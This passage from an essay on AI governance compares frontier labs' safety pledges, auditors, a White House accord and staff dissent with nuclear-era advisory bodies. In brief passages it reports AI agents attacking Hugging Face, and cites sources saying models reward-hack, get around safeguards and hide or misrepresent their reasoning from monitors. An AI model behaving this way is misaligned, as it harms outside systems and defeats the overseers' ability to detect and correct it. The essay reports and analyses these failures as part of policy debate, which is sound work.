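On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI. The council was to meet four times that year and could not block anything. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met. Google could do this whenever it wanted, as Nixon could with his science committee.

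OpenAI's board had much more authority. It was the board of a non-profit that controlled the company, and its directors had no duty to maximise investors' returns. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

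The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman and its aftermath were only partly a case of a safety board losing to commercial interests, as they are often described. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, which would have left it unable to stop the release, whatever its legal powers.

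The episode also matters for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The directors it elects could legally dismiss Amodei, but if most of the staff followed him to a rival, the board would control a much diminished company. Staff with valuable shares have a strong reason to side with whoever seems most likely to protect the shares' value.

### Evaluators, auditors and a standards body

In a September 2026 post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Amodei promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" to Anthropic. OpenAI said it would do the same, and by the end of November several evaluators had such access at Anthropic. Evaluators who see only a finished model rely on the company's account of how it behaved earlier. With employee-level access, they could also examine models during training and internal use, which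 is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They are still advisers, because the promise did not give them a vote on releases and employees cannot usually stop one.

Later that month, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, and the other signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The two-page accord asks developers of frontier models for four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine summarises:

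1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

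On 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the same day to review their compliance. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the minimum standards exist.

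Each company chooses its own auditor, who does not need a government licence. The Cato Institute considers this an advantage because the system can adapt quickly and avoids the usual failings of official licensing. Choosing its own auditor also gives a company a reason to pick a lenient one. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but American law sets accounting standards and a regulator inspects the auditors' work. The accord requires "robust" controls without naming anyone to decide what counts as robust.

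Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties of its own. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise to its customers. The Cato Institute welcomes that possibility but worries that, without stated limits on sanctions, officials could punish companies almost at will, as it thinks they did in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, objected to the accord, arguing in AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the danger.

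The third addition, a standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed in July, is still a plan. It would be modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American brokers. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Hassabis wanted the US government to back the body and independent experts to hold a majority on its board. In June, Amodei had argued for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, as aviation regulators can ground aircraft.

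By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to found the Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They hoped to launch it by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The authority would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Certification could fix one of the accord's weaknesses if the authority were willing to refuse it to auditors its founders had hired.

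FINRA is effective because American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, and a federal agency supervises it. Without government backing, the authority would have neither advantage. A broker can lose its business if FINRA expels it, whereas an AI developer could leave a voluntary body. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should answer for its own products. He could sign the accord without contradicting himself, because it asks each company to police itself.

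| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sees the findings | Power to block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Unclear | The developer; publication unclear | None announced |
| Auditors under the accord | The developer that hires them | A committee of the developer's board | None; the company must act on their reports |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Probably mostly the AI companies | Undecided | Undecided |

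### The antitrust suit

Any joint body must also avoid becoming an illegal agreement among competitors. On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the former xAI) in a federal court in California. They claim the companies agreed to slow their progress, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept a company's right to slow down by itself but object to an agreement that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

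The claim looks weak as a description of what happened on 12 September. Rivals may reach the same opinion and say so, and none of the replies set a speed, a date or a penalty. But the suit could still discourage cooperation, a risk that the biologists who agreed to wait in 1974 did not face because they had no customers who could sue them. If the developers are in an assurance game, each needs to know that the others will hold back, and discussing it may create evidence that is later used against them.

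Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The founders of the planned authority face a similar complaint from smaller competitors. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere accuses the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He agrees that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them.

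### Staff

The plaintiffs also cite *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026. It acknowledges "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which is a good answer to the plaintiffs' suggestion that each company should slow down alone. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026) reports that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to regulate the pace of development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

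About twenty times as many people signed this letter as signed Szilard's final petition in 1945, and they could publish it. But the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so it was hardly a staff protest against management. They addressed it to a government that could restrain all the American developers at once.

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported a more direct challenge, citing more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees feared that executives would put profit first, and several said their leaders had lost touch with how serious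 the risks were.

The sources worried about two technical problems. First, in reinforcement learning, a more capable model also becomes better at earning its reward by cheating, including by getting around safeguards. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's step-by-step reasoning to catch dangerous plans, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it.

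Anonymous sources are weak evidence of how widely a view is held, and worried people have more reason to call a reporter. But the companies' replies did not contradict the main claim. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage.

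That reply also points to a weakness in some employees' proposal that companies stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. The public would be safer from misuse, but unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. A company could also keep using its best models to build better ones, while outside reviewers who see models only before a release would have nothing to review.

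Staff can restrain a company by refusing to work, leaving or telling outsiders what they know. Protests by Google employees helped to obtain the company's 2018 pledge on weapons, and OpenAI employees reversed a board decision in 2023 by threatening to resign together. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. When one worried person resigns, colleagues can continue the work, as they did after Rotblat left Los Alamos, but Coxon could explain his reasons publicly at once. After the November report, Representative Greg Casar said the public should hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Nobody has shown that the report delayed a model.

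### How far the comparison with weapons advisers goes

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is software, it changes faster, private companies lead its development, and outsiders find it harder to inspect. Hatz replies that history can supply concepts and warnings even when two technologies differ, since learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. This argument is convincing for designing institutions but less helpful for predicting whether a promise will last, because that depends on whether the people making it face pressures similar to those in the nuclear case.

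Weapons scientists advised a single government, which could decide for the whole country. Truman overruled the General Advisory Committee, but he could have accepted its advice and stopped the American programme. Amodei has no authority over Google, even if he agrees entirely with his safety staff. AI employees therefore have less to learn from the 1945 petition's failure to reach the president, since their chief executives have signed the same letter as they have. Eisenhower's science advisers had the advantage of not depending on the testing programme for their salaries. That is more relevant now, because the accord's auditors will depend on the companies they judge.

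The lesson that secrecy defeats dissent also applies less strongly to AI companies. Truman forbade officials and advisers to discuss the hydrogen bomb in public, and Oppenheimer lost his clearance partly over his advice. An AI researcher can resign and publish a warning the same day. Companies still have some hold over their staff. Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing valuable shares. A larger problem is that outsiders cannot test a model that remains confidential. Hatz cites research by Zaidi and Dafoe, who found that secrecy in the early nuclear years damaged officials' own deliberations and the trust needed for cooperation. This finding becomes more relevant if companies keep their best models internal.

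The most hopeful precedents are weaker guides for AI companies, which have more money at stake. Nixon gave up biological weapons that his secretary of defense did not want, and the biologists who paused experiments in 1974 lost seven months of work but no sales. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.6 billion in 2025 to more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. The company's prospectus warns that competition could pull it away from its mission. A long pause could cost a developer the income that pays for its next model. But a company that needs customers and investors is also exposed to lawsuits and bad publicity in a way that the Los Alamos laboratory never was.

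A country that stole the design of an atomic bomb still needed factories to produce the fuel, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough computers to run it. The nuclear test pauses suggested that a leading country could freeze its advantage, but this is much less certain when a thief can copy the finished product. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that even with security as good as at Los Alamos, rivals would stay close behind, so developers should not leave safety research until just before they build powerful AI. Training a new frontier model does still require huge numbers of chips. Baker, whose work Hatz also reviews, thinks that if inspectors concentrated on chips, they could make verification no harder than problems nuclear arms control has handled before. The lessons from controlling uranium and plutonium may therefore be more useful than those from keeping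 designs secret.

A nuclear test happens at a known time, and other countries can often detect it. Fermi and Rabi's proposed pledge against the hydrogen bomb depended on this. An AI model's abilities, by contrast, emerge gradually through training, better prompting and new tools, and the developer decides when the evidence is strong enough to announce. OpenAI restarted its largest training run four days before it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical. If models can also hide their reasoning from testers, a dangerous capability may exist before even the developer knows. The lessons of the test bans therefore apply less well to AI, because members of those bans could at least agree on what would count as a breach. It is also hard to say how long any AI company's restraint has lasted.

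The bombing of Hiroshima settled the argument about whether the weapon worked, but the attack on Hugging Face did not persuade everyone that AI was dangerous. Two months later Trump was still dismissing warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, said that predictions of human extinction were "not grounded on science".
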